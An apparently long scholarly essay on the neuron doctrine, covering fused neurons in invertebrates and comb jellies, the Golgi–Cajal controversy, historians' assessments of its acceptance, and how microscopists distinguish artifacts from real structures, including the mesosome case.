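Fusion helps the squid escape quickly because a thicker axon conducts faster. In an axon without myelin, conduction speed rises roughly with the square root of the diameter, so an axon 100 times as thick conducts about 10 times as fast. The squid escapes by contracting its whole mantle at once, so the cells all send the same signal and lose little by sharing an axon. The shared axon still has a boundary at each end. It receives its signal from another giant fibre across a synaptic cleft and excites the muscle chemically.

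Earthworms have a similar arrangement. *Functional Organization of the Giant Fiber System of Lumbricus* (Bullock, 1945) describes three giant fibres that run the length of the nerve cord. In every segment several cell bodies send axons into them, but a slanting partition interrupts each fibre once per segment. Bullock called the fibres "chains of short compound axons". Frequent anastomoses also link the two outer fibres. Apáthy was therefore right that some invertebrate nerve cells are continuous. This doesn't confirm his account of neurofibrils, since a fused axon can conduct without any special thread running through it.

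Fusion is harmful when it joins neurons that carry different signals. In 2020 Rosina Giordano-Santini and colleagues made sensory neurons fuse in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* by giving them a protein that merges membranes, and the animals responded less well to odours. This result supports the objection Luciani and Berlucchi raised against Golgi, that a fused network would mix signals the animal has to keep separate.

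### The comb jelly's nerve net

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, are marine animals from one of the earliest branches of the animal family tree. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) reported that neurons in the net beneath the skin of the comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi* form a syncytium.

The team froze whole one-day-old animals under high pressure and used an electron microscope that photographs the surface of a block, shaves off a thin slice and photographs the next surface. Their largest reconstruction contained five neurons of the net, six neurons from the jelly inside the body and 22 probable sensory cells. The branches of all five net neurons ran into one another without a membrane between them. They found no synapses between these neurons, and smaller reconstructions from two other animals gave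 the same result.

Poor preservation can make separate cells look joined, so a report of fusion needs more scrutiny than a report of a gap. Burkhardt and colleagues could recognise gap junctions in the swimming combs and chemical synapses from the net to other cells, so they are unlikely to have overlooked such contacts within the net. Earlier work had also failed to detect innexins, the proteins needed for gap junctions, being made in the net's cell bodies.

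The team's dye experiment is harder to interpret than the electron micrographs and provides weaker evidence. They injected DiI, a fluorescent dye that dissolves in membranes, into one cell of a two-cell embryo. Most of the later fluorescence stayed in one half of the body, but it appeared in net neurons throughout the animal. Because DiI moves along membranes and is not expected to cross a gap junction, this fits a single continuous membrane. But neurons could also have carried the dye with them as they migrated from the labelled half.

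Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, replied that only five of the 33 neurons studied were fused, and that the animals had only just hatched. The first objection is weakened by the fact that the other 28 cells belonged to different types, and every net neuron in the reconstruction was fused. The second is fair, and Burkhardt and colleagues made it themselves. Moroz had seen a similar net in the tentacle pocket of an adult of another species, but he thinks most ctenophore nets are built differently. Strands that look like single fibres can be bundles of thin, tightly packed ones. He also argues that chemical signals dominate in these animals, because a magnesium-rich solution, which suppresses synaptic transmission, stops the coordinated beating of their hairs.

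A follow-up study found a second kind of fused neuron. In *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,011 cells in and around the gravity-sensing organ of a five-day-old *Mnemiopsis*. Three of its neurons have branches that loop and rejoin, and each has two to five nuclei. Unlike the net beneath the skin, these three communicate with each other through chemical synapses. They formed 352 of the 396 synapses the team identified. The organ therefore contains separate units connected by synapses, as Cajal would have expected, but each unit has more than one nucleus.

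It is still unclear how syncytial neurons arise. They might divide incompletely and stay connected, as in Hensen's theory, or they might begin apart and fuse later. No one has established that an impulse spreads through a whole syncytial net. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, say that testing this will require a way to film calcium signals in ctenophores. They also describe how two injured ctenophores can fuse into one and contract in rhythm, perhaps because their nets join.

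### Thin tubes between dendrites

In 2025, Minhyeok Chang, Hyung-Bae Kwon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported a possible form of continuity in the mammalian cortex. *Intercellular communication in the brain through a dendritic nanotubular network* describes thin tubes, rich in the protein actin, that run directly from one dendrite to another.

Dendrites put out many fine projections, and one that only touches a neighbouring dendrite can look like a bridge between the two. The team examined the tubes in cultured neurons with super-resolution microscopy. In images of brain tissue, they used machine learning to distinguish the tubes from dendritic spines by shape. They also reported that calcium signals, small molecules and amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, travelled along the tubes. In mice bred to develop amyloid-beta deposits, the tubes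 increased in number before the deposits appeared.

For the neuron doctrine, the main question is whether a tube opens into both cells. A classifier can distinguish a tube from a spine by shape, but shape is weak evidence of whether a membrane closes one end. Calcium and small molecules could cross a closed end through gap junctions, as they do in tubes between some other kinds of cultured cells. Amyloid-beta is too large for gap junctions, but one cell can release it and another can take it up without an open tube.

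Biologists have argued about similar tubes since Amin Rustom and colleagues described them in cultured cells in 2004. Sceptics object that conditions in a dish may encourage such tubes to form, that no known protein marks them specifically, and that it is hard to recognise an open end with a light microscope. These objections also apply to the dendritic tubes, though less strongly to those found in brain tissue. The best evidence would be an unbroken series of electron micrographs that follows a tube into both dendrites and shows no membrane across it. Until micrographs show this for many tubes, the tubes are better evidence for exchange between dendrites than for a shared interior.

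### How much of Golgi's theory survives

Some neuroscientists think these discoveries partly vindicate Golgi. Agnati, Guidolin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Structure and Function*, call Golgi's and Cajal's views "highly complementary". Whether these researchers are right depends on which of Golgi's claims they mean.

Golgi had good reason to say that nerve cells act in groups. Electrical coupling helps neighbouring inhibitory cells fire together, and a squid's fused neurons can hardly avoid doing so. But neurons with only chemical synapses also act in groups, so group action is compatible with the neuron doctrine. Golgi's stronger claim, that cells work together "instead of working individually", goes too far, because even electrically coupled cells usually have different voltages and can fire separately.

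Direct links between nerve cells also exist, but in mammals they are mostly not where Golgi's theory placed them. The well-established ones join dendrites or cell bodies, and the tubes reported in 2025 join dendrites. Golgi's network consisted of axon branches, and he had rejected joined dendrites as Gerlach's mistake. The links are closer to Gerlach's theory, although he thought the branches merged rather than connected through pores.

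Golgi came closer to modern physiology when he suggested that bare fibres could pass an impulse without fusing. Faber and Pereda (2018), in *Two forms of electrical transmission between neurons*, distinguish currents that flow through low-resistance channels from the effects of electric fields, which need no channels. In 1963, Furshpan and Takahisa Furukawa found a field effect in the goldfish, where impulses in nearby axons stop a large neuron called the Mauthner cell from firing. But this effect blocks an impulse where Golgi expected one to pass. If bare contact were enough to transmit impulses in any direction, the tightly packed axons of the brain would excite one another constantly.

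Agnati and colleagues also compare Golgi's network with volume transmission, in which a chemical spreads through the fluid between cells and acts on distant ones. The resemblance is loose, and in 2007 Berlucchi had rejected earlier comparisons of this kind, writing that volume transmission has nothing to do with Golgi's network. He is surely right about the anatomy, because the chemical travels outside the cells.

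Golgi was being defended on physiological grounds before there was evidence from gap junctions. Berlucchi describes how the young Giuseppe Moruzzi, later a leading neurophysiologist, stained the cerebellum in the laboratory of Golgi's pupil Antonio Pensa and concluded that the baskets around Purkinje cells could not be endings. By 1946 Moruzzi accepted that synapses were fundamental to the nervous system. He still thought that electrical effects outside synapses, which might help to spread epileptic seizures, revived Golgi's doctrine, and that whether the fibres were continuous or contiguous mattered little to a physiologist. But Golgi had rested his case on anatomy, so the distinction mattered a great deal to him. Berlucchi finds it ironic, "if not slightly offensive", to declare Golgi right about function while conceding that he was wrong about what he saw.

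Golgi's central claim was that axon branches form a network throughout the grey matter, and nothing found since supports it. Berlucchi wrote in 2007 that there was no evidence of axons fusing in this way. Anatomists have since reconstructed much larger pieces of brain. The MICrONS project, published in 2025, covered about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and detected roughly half a billion synapses. If axon branches were generally fused, anatomists could not have traced them to separate cells.

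Researchers could still miss a rare fusion. The software that traces cells through such volumes often joins two by mistake, and the people who correct its output treat an object with two cell bodies as an error to be split. They check the membranes first, so a clear fusion should make them hesitate, but they are not looking for one.

Golgi declined to use Apáthy's results in invertebrates as evidence for his network in vertebrates, even though they suited him. By that standard, the fused cells of squid, worms and comb jellies should not count as evidence for it either. Sherrington also distinguished invertebrates from vertebrates, so an exception in a squid would not necessarily have surprised either man.

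### Revision or exceptions

Sixty years after his work on earthworms, Theodore Bullock and five colleagues published *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux* (2005), which argued for revising the doctrine. They accepted that a neuron is a separate cell but objected to treating it as the basic unit of function. They pointed to gap junctions, slow changes in voltage, impulses that begin in dendrites, chemicals released outside synapses, and signals between neurons and glia. In their view, part of a neuron can process information by itself, and so can a group of neurons together with other cells.

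This is a good case against the claim that each neuron is an independent working unit, and against dynamic polarization as a universal law. It largely doesn't affect the anatomical claim that neurons are separate cells. Gap junctions qualify that claim only if "separate" means that no ion may pass directly from one cell to another, which is a stricter standard than biologists apply to other tissues. Liver cells are also linked by gap junctions, but biologists don't describe the liver as a syncytium.

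Moroz disagrees, arguing that the doctrine applies "in full" even to comb jellies and that their fused neurons are later specialisations. He quotes Cajal's concession that the separateness of neurons could "sustain some exceptions". Cajal made this concession before anyone had found these fused neurons, so his defenders did not invent it to save the theory. But he set no limit on the number of exceptions, so almost any find could pass as one.

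This hardly matters for vertebrates yet, because there is no well-established case of their mature neurons routinely sharing one interior. Comb jellies are a harder case. If adults of most species have syncytial nets beneath the skin, fusion is normal in a major part of their nervous system, and Moroz's "in full" will be hard to defend. If the nets break up into separate cells as the animals grow, or occur in only a few species, his description of them as exceptions will be reasonable.

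## Historians on whether the neuron doctrine was justified when accepted

Most anatomists accepted the neuron doctrine about half a century before anyone saw a synaptic cleft. Electron microscopy later supported their view of vertebrate synapses, but they could have been right without having good reasons at the time. Historians have argued more about who deserves credit for the doctrine than about whether the evidence justified accepting it. Their work still helps answer the second question, because it establishes much of what anatomists knew and when.

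Cajal never observed the gap between neurons. He inferred it from the uncoloured places in his preparations, according to *A Cold Day in Stockholm* (2023), a history of the rivalry in the magazine *Distillations*. In the standard story, however, Cajal saw the truth and Golgi was too stubborn to admit it. The same article describes Golgi as a "prisoner" of his idea, while Cajal "did not deceive himself" into seeing connections. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* (October 2025) calls it ironic that Golgi defended the reticular theory despite the clarity of his own stain.

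Much of the standard story comes from Cajal. Distillations traces Golgi's poor reputation to the harsh attacks in the second volume of Cajal's memoirs, published in 1917. The usual account of how badly the Stockholm audience took Golgi's lecture also depends on Cajal's recollections, which are not always reliable. Cajal wrote that he first saw the black reaction in 1887, but Juan de Carlos of the Cajal Institute told Bock about a Golgi-stained slide of cerebral cortex that Cajal had dated 1886 by hand. De Carlos does not know which date is wrong. The discrepancy is small, but it is a good reason to prefer dated slides and papers to the memoirs where they disagree.

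### Who had the evidence before Cajal

Bock objects that the emphasis on Cajal has hidden the work of others. He credits Schäfer with first stating that nerve cells are discontinuous, and Nansen with the first explicit rebuttal of the reticular theory. He adds two lesser-known cases. In 1881 Armauer Hansen, Nansen's mentor in Bergen, reported that the motor nerves of leeches end on the muscle in triangular thickenings and do not rejoin. In 1884 the Swedish anatomist Gustaf Retzius found only free nerve endings in the inner ears of several kinds of vertebrate.

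Gordon Shepherd's *Foundations of the Neuron Doctrine* (1991), the best-known modern history of the subject, follows a similar order, describing how the theory began to take form with His, Forel and Nansen before turning to Cajal. It also has a chapter on the young Sigmund Freud's studies of nerve cells.

De Carlos and Borrell, who both work at the Cajal Institute in Madrid, give these predecessors much less credit. They write that His, Nansen and Forel suggested the individuality of the neuron but "had never demonstrated it". That is true, but it is also true of Cajal if "demonstrated" means showing a boundary between two cells. Unlike the others, though, Cajal traced a large number of axon endings in the brain to particular kinds of cell.

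The dispute over credit matters here because evidence can justify a belief only for people who have it. Schäfer's work on jellyfish was good evidence in 1878, but hardly anyone who accepted the neuron doctrine in the 1890s seems to have known about it. Hansen's work on leeches and Retzius's on the ear would have helped little even if everyone had read them, since both concerned endings outside the brain, where free endings were less controversial. The evidence anatomists had in 1891 was therefore narrower than Bock's list suggests, and consisted mainly of the work Waldeyer reviewed.

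### When anatomists accepted the doctrine

Historians usually date acceptance of the neuron doctrine to the 1890s. Waldeyer's review appeared as six articles between 29 October and 10 December 1891, and DeFelipe writes that by the end of the century the doctrine was the most accepted theory of how the nervous system is organised. Cajal claimed slightly less in his 1906 Nobel lecture, saying that "many neurologists and physiologists" accepted it (quoted by Thomson).

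Golgi's remark the day before that the doctrine was going out of favour looks like wishful thinking, since he admitted that most of his colleagues still held it. But he had some grounds for the remark. Bethe and Apáthy had attracted attention with their work on neurofibrils, and Berlucchi reports that Luciani's textbook of 1905 gave Golgi's ideas lukewarm support against the "decadent" theory of independent neurons. Cajal also had an opponent in Spain, Eduardo García Solá, rector of the University of Granada and its professor of general pathology. *The renaissance of the neuron doctrine*, by Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou, describes Cajal's reply to him, and its title implies that the doctrine had lost ground.

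Some people still considered the question open long afterwards. By 1923 Luciani preferred the neuron doctrine, but he wrote that the controversy would be settled in the future. In 1933, a year before his death, Cajal published *¿Neuronismo o reticularismo?*, whose subtitle refers to "objective proofs" that nerve cells are anatomical units. The neuroanatomist Maxwell Cowan, whom Bock quotes, wrote that this book "finally laid to rest the issue". That overstates the book's effect, since Stöhr was still defending his terminal reticulum after the Second World War. The most defensible dating is that a majority of anatomists had accepted the doctrine in the 1890s and serious opposition ended in the 1950s.

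Bock suggests that the slow decline of the reticular theory fits the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The ages of the scientists involved don't fit this explanation well. Kölliker was 72 when he abandoned the reticular theory in Berlin in 1889, while Apáthy, Held, Bethe and Stöhr, who kept it going, were all younger than Cajal. The theory gained new supporters because new stains kept producing images in which nerve cells looked continuous.

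### A revolution or a first paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the concepts and practices that researchers in a field share. In a revolution, results that the old paradigm cannot explain build up, and an incompatible paradigm replaces it. Kuhn at first also held that the two paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning that their followers use the same words differently and cannot fully understand each other.

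Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, argues that the neuron doctrine was the field's first paradigm rather than a revolution in Kuhn's sense, and that it grew out of a "pre-paradigm" state in which no single idea dominated. Parker also uses the case to dispute the philosopher John Bickle's view that new tools drive revolutions in neuroscience. He argues that the Golgi stain cannot have produced the neuron doctrine by itself, because both sides used it. In his view, the key advance was Cajal's insight that he should study simpler animals and early stages of development.

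De Carlos and Borrell call Gerlach's theory the most widely accepted one until Cajal's discoveries, which gives some reason to think there was an earlier paradigm. Parker's view that there was none still seems better, because Gerlach, Golgi, Bethe and Nissl each described a different network, often with a different stain. They shared a popular idea but few concepts or methods. Parker is less convincing about tools, since Cajal's use of young animals, which stain better, was as much an improvement in technique as a new idea.

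Golgi and Cajal understood each other quite well, so it makes sense to ask which of them had the better reasons. Golgi read out Waldeyer's definition of the neuron and disputed it point by point, and the two men disagreed about where particular fibres went after they reached a Purkinje cell. The question would make little sense if this had been a Kuhnian revolution in which the two sides could not understand each other, because there would be no common standard by which to judge them.

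### Authority, cell theory and national schools

Cajal said that his ideas spread quickly because of "the great authority of Kölliker". Kölliker edited a leading zoological journal and learned Spanish to read Cajal's papers. Before that, Cajal complained, other anatomists had ignored his publications or mentioned them with contempt. Cajal's university refused to pay for a trip to Berlin, so he paid for it himself and took his Zeiss microscope and his best slides.

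Authority had worked just as well for the reticular theory. *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal and his research* attributes the theory's easy acceptance in the 1860s to the standing of Kölliker and Gerlach and the lack of any evidence against it. Kölliker's prestige can therefore explain how fast an idea spread but not why he switched theories. The record suggests that evidence persuaded him. He changed his mind after looking at Cajal's preparations, though he had supported the network and had no obvious reason to help an unknown professor from Barcelona. Many of those who followed him may have relied on his word, but Retzius recalled that others at the meeting were also "enchanted" by the slides, and many went home intending to try the method.

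The general cell theory probably made the neuron doctrine more attractive. The historian of science Marc Klein called the neuron theory "an orthodox sub-chapter" of the cell theory, as quoted in Tixier-Vidal's *De la théorie cellulaire à la théorie neuronale* (2010). In 1923, Luciani wrote that the neuron doctrine agreed with the cell theory and fit physiology better. Bock is puzzled that reticularists could accept a network when the cell theory was so well established.

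The history of the cell theory makes it less puzzling that some biologists doubted nerve cells were separate. Theodor Schwann, who extended the theory to animals in 1839, thought that new cells crystallise out of a fluid. Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow corrected him in the 1850s, showing that cells come from other cells. Biologists had therefore already revised one main part of the theory, and they knew that cells fuse to form muscle fibres. It was reasonable to expect nerve cells to be separate, but biologists still needed evidence from the nervous system. The cell theory also doesn't explain who took which side. Golgi treated Virchow's *Cellular Pathology* as his bible, according to Distillations, and Cajal found the same book revolutionary.

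National habits may have delayed the dispute more than they influenced its outcome. De Carlos and Borrell, citing Cajal's memoirs, say that Golgi's black reaction made little impact at first because French and German specialists thought it dishonourable to work with other people's methods. A simpler explanation is that Golgi published it without illustrations in an Italian journal with a small circulation.

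Once the argument began, it did not divide neatly by country. Germans led both camps, Lugaro defended the neuron doctrine in Italy, and García Solá attacked it in Spain. Pavia is the clearest case of a local school. Golgi's pupil Antonio Pensa continued to teach the diffuse nerve network and passed the idea on to his student Moruzzi.

### Three standards of justification

Whether acceptance was justified depends on how much evidence one demands. A strict standard requires direct observation of the boundary between two nerve cells. A second asks which theory best explains all the evidence, including evidence from experiments that involve no microscope. A third, fruitfulness, asks whether a theory leads to good research. Applied to the claim that vertebrate neurons are separate cells, they give these results:

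| Standard | 1891 | 1906 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Best explanation | Met against Gerlach's network, doubtful against Golgi's | Probably met | Met for the brain and spinal cord |
| Fruitfulness | Promising, but too early to judge | Met | Clearly met |

Under the first standard, scientists should have suspended judgement between the neuron doctrine and Golgi's network for sixty years, until the 1950s. That standard seems too demanding. Most physicists accepted atoms by about 1910, long before any instrument could produce an image of one, because several different ways of counting them gave similar answers.

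The second standard is more useful, but it depends on how many of the findings could share one error. Suppose there is a probability *b* that the links between nerve cells are too fine for any light microscopist to detect, so that fused cells always look separate. Suppose also that, without this problem, each finding of separate cells would be three times as likely if they really are separate as if they are fused. Then *n* such findings favour separation by a factor of

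1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*) / 3ⁿ).

If *b* is 0.2, four findings give a factor of about 4.8, and further findings can never raise it above 5. These figures are invented, but they show why the combined case from His, Forel, Nansen and Cajal in 1891 was weaker than one might expect from four separate lines of work. The limit hardly applies to Gerlach's claim that dendrites join, because silver fills dendrites well and *b* was therefore small.

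Sherrington's work on reflexes did not depend on seeing fine links between cells. In the example, one more finding of the same strength but with no shared error would triple the factor, to about 14. Parker points out that separate neurons made it easier to explain delay, inhibition and summation, in which several weak stimuli together produce a reflex that none could produce alone. By 1906 this had shifted the balance of evidence further towards separate cells. But Held and Bethe had also added contrary evidence, so one can say no more than "probably met".

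The neuron doctrine was better justified in 1933 than Cajal's book suggested. By then, Harrison's cultures and Loewi's work on chemical transmission also supported it. The book left out Sherrington's support, so it relied heavily on the kind of evidence most likely to share an error.

The doctrine met the standard of fruitfulness more easily than any other. Guillery defends it only as a practical tool, and Hardcastle (2017), in *Neuron doctrine*, holds that an approximation of it still helps guide research. Tixier-Vidal sees it as a simplification that neuroscience needed until the middle of the twentieth century and then outgrew. All three views could be right even if parts of the doctrine are false.

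Cajal also argued that the reticular theory was unfruitful. He wrote that if everything in the nervous system were continuous with everything else, this would mean "the absolute unsearchability of the soul". That is a reason to hope the theory is wrong, but he knew that such hopes prove nothing. In Stockholm he said that a continuous network would be very convenient, but that nature seems unaware of our need for convenience. The same objection applies to preferring separate neurons because they are easier to study.

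A false theory can also give good results. Parker describes how the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated nearly the right speed of sound using a faulty measurement and the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid, because the two errors cancelled out. Good results are therefore a stronger reason to work with a theory than to believe it. Many anatomists in the 1890s may have worked with the neuron doctrine without distinguishing that from believing it.

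### Was Golgi's doubt reasonable?

The best case for Golgi starts from the neuron doctrine's broad claims, including that each neuron works independently. In 1906 there was little evidence for this, and Cajal more or less conceded the point. In the passage Thomson quotes, he called the doctrine an "inevitable postulate" but said that some of the physiological conclusions drawn from it were not "unimpeachable dogmas". He also would not rule out in advance that the brain contains some undiscovered network as well as separate neurons.

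Golgi could also point to changes Cajal had made under pressure. The sensory cells of the spinal ganglia have a single fibre that divides in a T shape, with one branch from the skin and another to the spinal cord. In the original version of dynamic polarization, the impulse passed through the cell body. Golgi (1906) noted that Cajal had since allowed it to pass directly from one branch to the other, bypassing the cell body. Such a revision may be correct, but a sceptic could fairly ask what observation would count against the theory if its supporters kept adjusting it.

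The neuron doctrine was also open to doubt because competent anatomists such as Held reported continuity, the evidence from embryos did not cover adults, and no instrument could show the disputed gap. Bock writes that reticularists were not "being irrational", because they based their opinion on what they saw through inadequate microscopes. He is referring mainly to Gerlach's generation, but his point still partly applied to the finest axon branches in 1906.

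These arguments justify doubting the neuron doctrine, but not believing in the diffuse nerve network, for which Golgi had less evidence than Cajal had for separate cells. Golgi demanded observation from his opponents and once asked whether their work was "really doing anatomy or rather exercising imagination". By that standard he should have treated his own network as a conjecture, because he had lost sight of the fibres before they reached it. Instead he told his Stockholm audience that the network proved continuity. He also took little account of what others had published since the 1880s. Bock explains this partly by Golgi's other duties, which included research on malaria, the rectorship of his university and a seat in the Italian Senate. These duties make the neglect understandable, but Golgi should still have known the evidence for the doctrine he lectured against in 1906.

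Berlucchi is the bluntest, calling Golgi's position "a stubborn defense of an indefensible theory" and his only major scientific mistake. That is fair for the network as Golgi presented it in 1906, but it would be too harsh for 1885, when there was almost no evidence for free axon endings and a network of axon branches was a reasonable guess.

Some historians try to reconcile Golgi and Cajal rather than choose between them. Mazzarello, in *Nets without nodes and vice versa*, a talk given in Pavia in 2006, argues that each man had half of modern neuroscience. Golgi had the net, the idea that complex functions come from many cells acting together, and Cajal had the nodes, the specific contacts now called synapses. This is a little unfair to Cajal, who drew chains of neurons with arrows to show the path of the impulse. It also has no bearing on whether Golgi's doubt was justified, because a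 theory can contain a valuable idea about function and still have poor evidence for its anatomy, and Mazzarello accepts that Golgi's net was anatomically wrong.

Pensa tried a different compromise in his histology textbook. He believed the nervous system contains both synapses and a diffuse network, and that an impulse might use either, depending on the circumstances. But Berlucchi explains that Pensa thought even the best preparations could not show whether the network's fibrils were continuous or only touching. Golgi's evidence would have supported that much caution in 1906.

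## How microscopists tell artifacts from real structure

When a slide cannot show whether two fibrils join or only touch, microscopists usually check with a different method. Philosophers call this robustness reasoning, which means inferring that a feature is real because methods with different sources of error all show it.

### Why agreement counts

The standard account of robustness comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), which describes four steps. A researcher studies several independent ways of detecting something, looks for what stays the same in their results, works out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explains any disagreements.

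He argues partly from probability. If a procedure has *m* steps and each independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the procedure succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. Preparing and viewing tissue in an electron microscope takes about six steps (fixing, drying, embedding, cutting, staining and imaging). If each has a 5 percent chance of distorting the result, the image is sound only about 74 percent of the time. But three such procedures with no source of error in common would all fail less than 2 percent of the time.

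Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, argues that two different kinds of microscope are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. His example is the "dense bodies" in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. These small dots appear in a low-power electron microscope without any stain, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. He mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares and took electron micrographs of them. He then stained the most distinctive slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed the same squares under a light microscope. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures, and Skaer realized within five minutes that they were not artifacts.

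Electron microscopy passes electrons through a slice of the specimen, while fluorescence microscopy detects light given off by a dye. These physical processes have almost nothing in common. Hacking writes that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern, though he accepts that such agreement is not conclusive.

The comparison is good evidence that the electron beam did not create the dots. It is weaker evidence about the preparation, because both images came from the same slices. If slicing had created the dots, they would have appeared in both images.

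Agreement between methods can be much stronger evidence when the methods fail independently. Suppose a structure is as likely to be real as not, and each method shows it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the structure is real by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7. Three independent positive results raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 27/28. If all three methods share one flaw in the preparation, so that they always give the same result, three positive results raise the odds to only 3 to 1.

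| Results | Odds that the structure is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent methods show it | 27 to 1 | 96 percent |
| Three methods with one shared flaw show it | 3 to 1 | 75 percent |
| Three independent methods show it, a fourth does not | 27 to 7 | 79 percent |
| Three methods with one shared flaw show it, an independent one does not | 3 to 7 | 30 percent |

Wimsatt warns that a result can look robust when the methods behind it are not independent. He takes an example from evolutionary biology, where twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection between groups, not individuals) nearly all predicted that it would rarely matter. When the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, it had a strong effect. Wade then found that every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five of the models made all five.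 Both supporters and sceptics of group selection had built these models, so researchers can disagree and still use methods that are not independent.

Insisting that observations agree can also remove something real. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many pictures of Mars to average out random noise. This also erased the moon Deimos, because it was in a different place in each picture. They recovered it only because they already knew it was there. A microscopist who trusts only what appears in every preparation could discard a rare fusion between two nerve cells.

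### Breaking the circle between data and technique

Agreement between methods helps only if the methods work, and the sociologist Harry Collins argued in the 1980s that experimenters cannot establish this without circular reasoning. They judge a technique by whether it gives the correct result, but they need a working technique to find out what the correct result is. Collins called this the experimenters' regress and held that experiment alone cannot break it. Electron microscopists came close to this kind of reasoning when they treated tightly packed brain cells as a sign of good preservation, since any method that showed more space between the cells then looked like a bad one.

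In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Culp (1995) accepts that researchers need theory to interpret the raw data from any technique. She argues that they can still avoid circular reasoning by using several techniques that depend on different theories. An error in one theory should not affect the results that depend on the others, so agreement between the techniques does not rest on assumptions shared by everyone in the field.

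Two methods of reading DNA, both published in 1977 and both cited by Culp, illustrate the idea. Allan Maxam and Walter Gilbert used chemicals to break DNA at particular letters of its sequence. Frederick Sanger's group copied DNA with an enzyme and made the copying stop at particular letters. DNA has four letters, so two unrelated readings of ten letters would match by chance about once in a million (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Such detailed agreement is much stronger evidence than two methods giving the same yes-or-no answer, and the matching positions of Skaer's dots were persuasive for the same reason. However, both DNA methods sort the fragments by length in a gel, so a fault in the gel could cause the same error in both.

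Culp's reply works only if researchers can tell which techniques are independent. To do so, they need some knowledge of how each technique can fail, and that knowledge can't come from the disputed result.

### The rise and fall of the mesosome

Philosophers have tested these ideas on the mesosome, a folded pocket of membrane that electron microscopists saw inside bacteria. George Chapman and James Hillier described such structures in 1953 as "peripheral bodies", and Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. Woutera van Iterson called them chondrioids because she thought they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria. Mesosomes appeared regularly in thin sections of Gram-positive bacteria, which have thick cell walls, when the cells were fixed with osmium tetroxide.

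Mesosomes also seemed to have a function. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that the growing membrane pulls the two copies apart before the cell divides. Mesosomes often touched the DNA in micrographs, and Antoinette Ryter's serial sections suggested that they formed the attachment and split in two along with the DNA. Hacking says that people become convinced a structure is real partly by working out what it does, but here a plausible function gave people more confidence in an artifact.

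Doubts arose in van Iterson's own laboratory, where her colleague Nanne Nanninga began freeze-fracturing the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* around 1967. He froze the cells, broke them open in a vacuum and coated the broken surface with metal to make a replica for the electron microscope. The break tends to run through the middle of a membrane, so the replica shows wide stretches of the membrane.

Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching*, described the surfaces of mesosomes in detail and called the membranes of cells he had fixed with osmium "surprisingly well preserved". He later changed his mind, and in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023) he recalls concluding "eventually" that unfixed cells showed no mesosomes, but that they appeared if he fixed the cells with osmium before freezing them. A colleague's memoir,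 *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, gives the same account of the unfixed cells.

This comparison was better than adding another method, because Nanninga froze, broke and coated both sets of cells and changed only the fixation. Someone who believed in mesosomes could still argue that osmium had protected the mesosomes from damage by freezing. The inventors of freeze-fracturing had found that frozen yeast could grow again after thawing, which was some evidence against this argument, but the same may not be true of *Bacillus subtilis*.

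The absence of mesosomes from the unfixed cells was evidence against them because freeze-fracturing shows membranes very well, so it should have revealed a large membranous structure. The region containing the DNA was also hard to make out in these cells, but this was not evidence that bacteria lack DNA, since their DNA has no membrane around it to split.

When Nanninga presented his results at conferences, he met "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility". He softened the last sentence of his 1971 paper to say only that "some care is needed" in interpreting fixed material. The titles of other papers show how slowly opinion changed. A 1975 review still called mesosomes "membranous bacterial organelles". In 1976 Manuel Silva and colleagues, who had studied how mesosomes vary with fixation, asked whether they were "real structures or artifacts". By 1981 Hans Ebersold and colleagues were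 calling them "method dependent artifacts".

Later work avoided fixatives. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues examined frozen sections without fixing, staining or drying them, and resolved the layers of the cell envelope to about 3 nanometres. By the mid to late 1980s, most microbiologists had concluded that living bacteria do not contain mesosomes.

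### Did robustness reverse the verdict?

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome as a case against robustness in *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes* (1993). *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) summarises his argument. For fifteen years microscopists treated images from a variety of preparations as support for mesosomes, then decided that those preparations had created the mesosomes. Rasmussen concluded that robustness had not enabled them to "decide reliably between conflicting observations". He compared the episode with Collins's study of gravity waves, in which physicists judged experiments by their results.

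Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research literature leads to the opposite conclusion. She argued that the more robust body of data eventually counted against mesosomes, and that microscopists used robustness to reject them and were justified in doing so.

The invented figures in the table show how the same images can support either reading. In this example, three chemically fixed preparations show mesosomes and one unfixed preparation does not. If the fixed preparations are independent, the probability that mesosomes are real is 79 percent. If they share a flaw in the fixation, it drops to 30 percent. Microscopists therefore could not have settled the matter by counting how many methods showed mesosomes. They first had to find out that fixation was a shared source of error.

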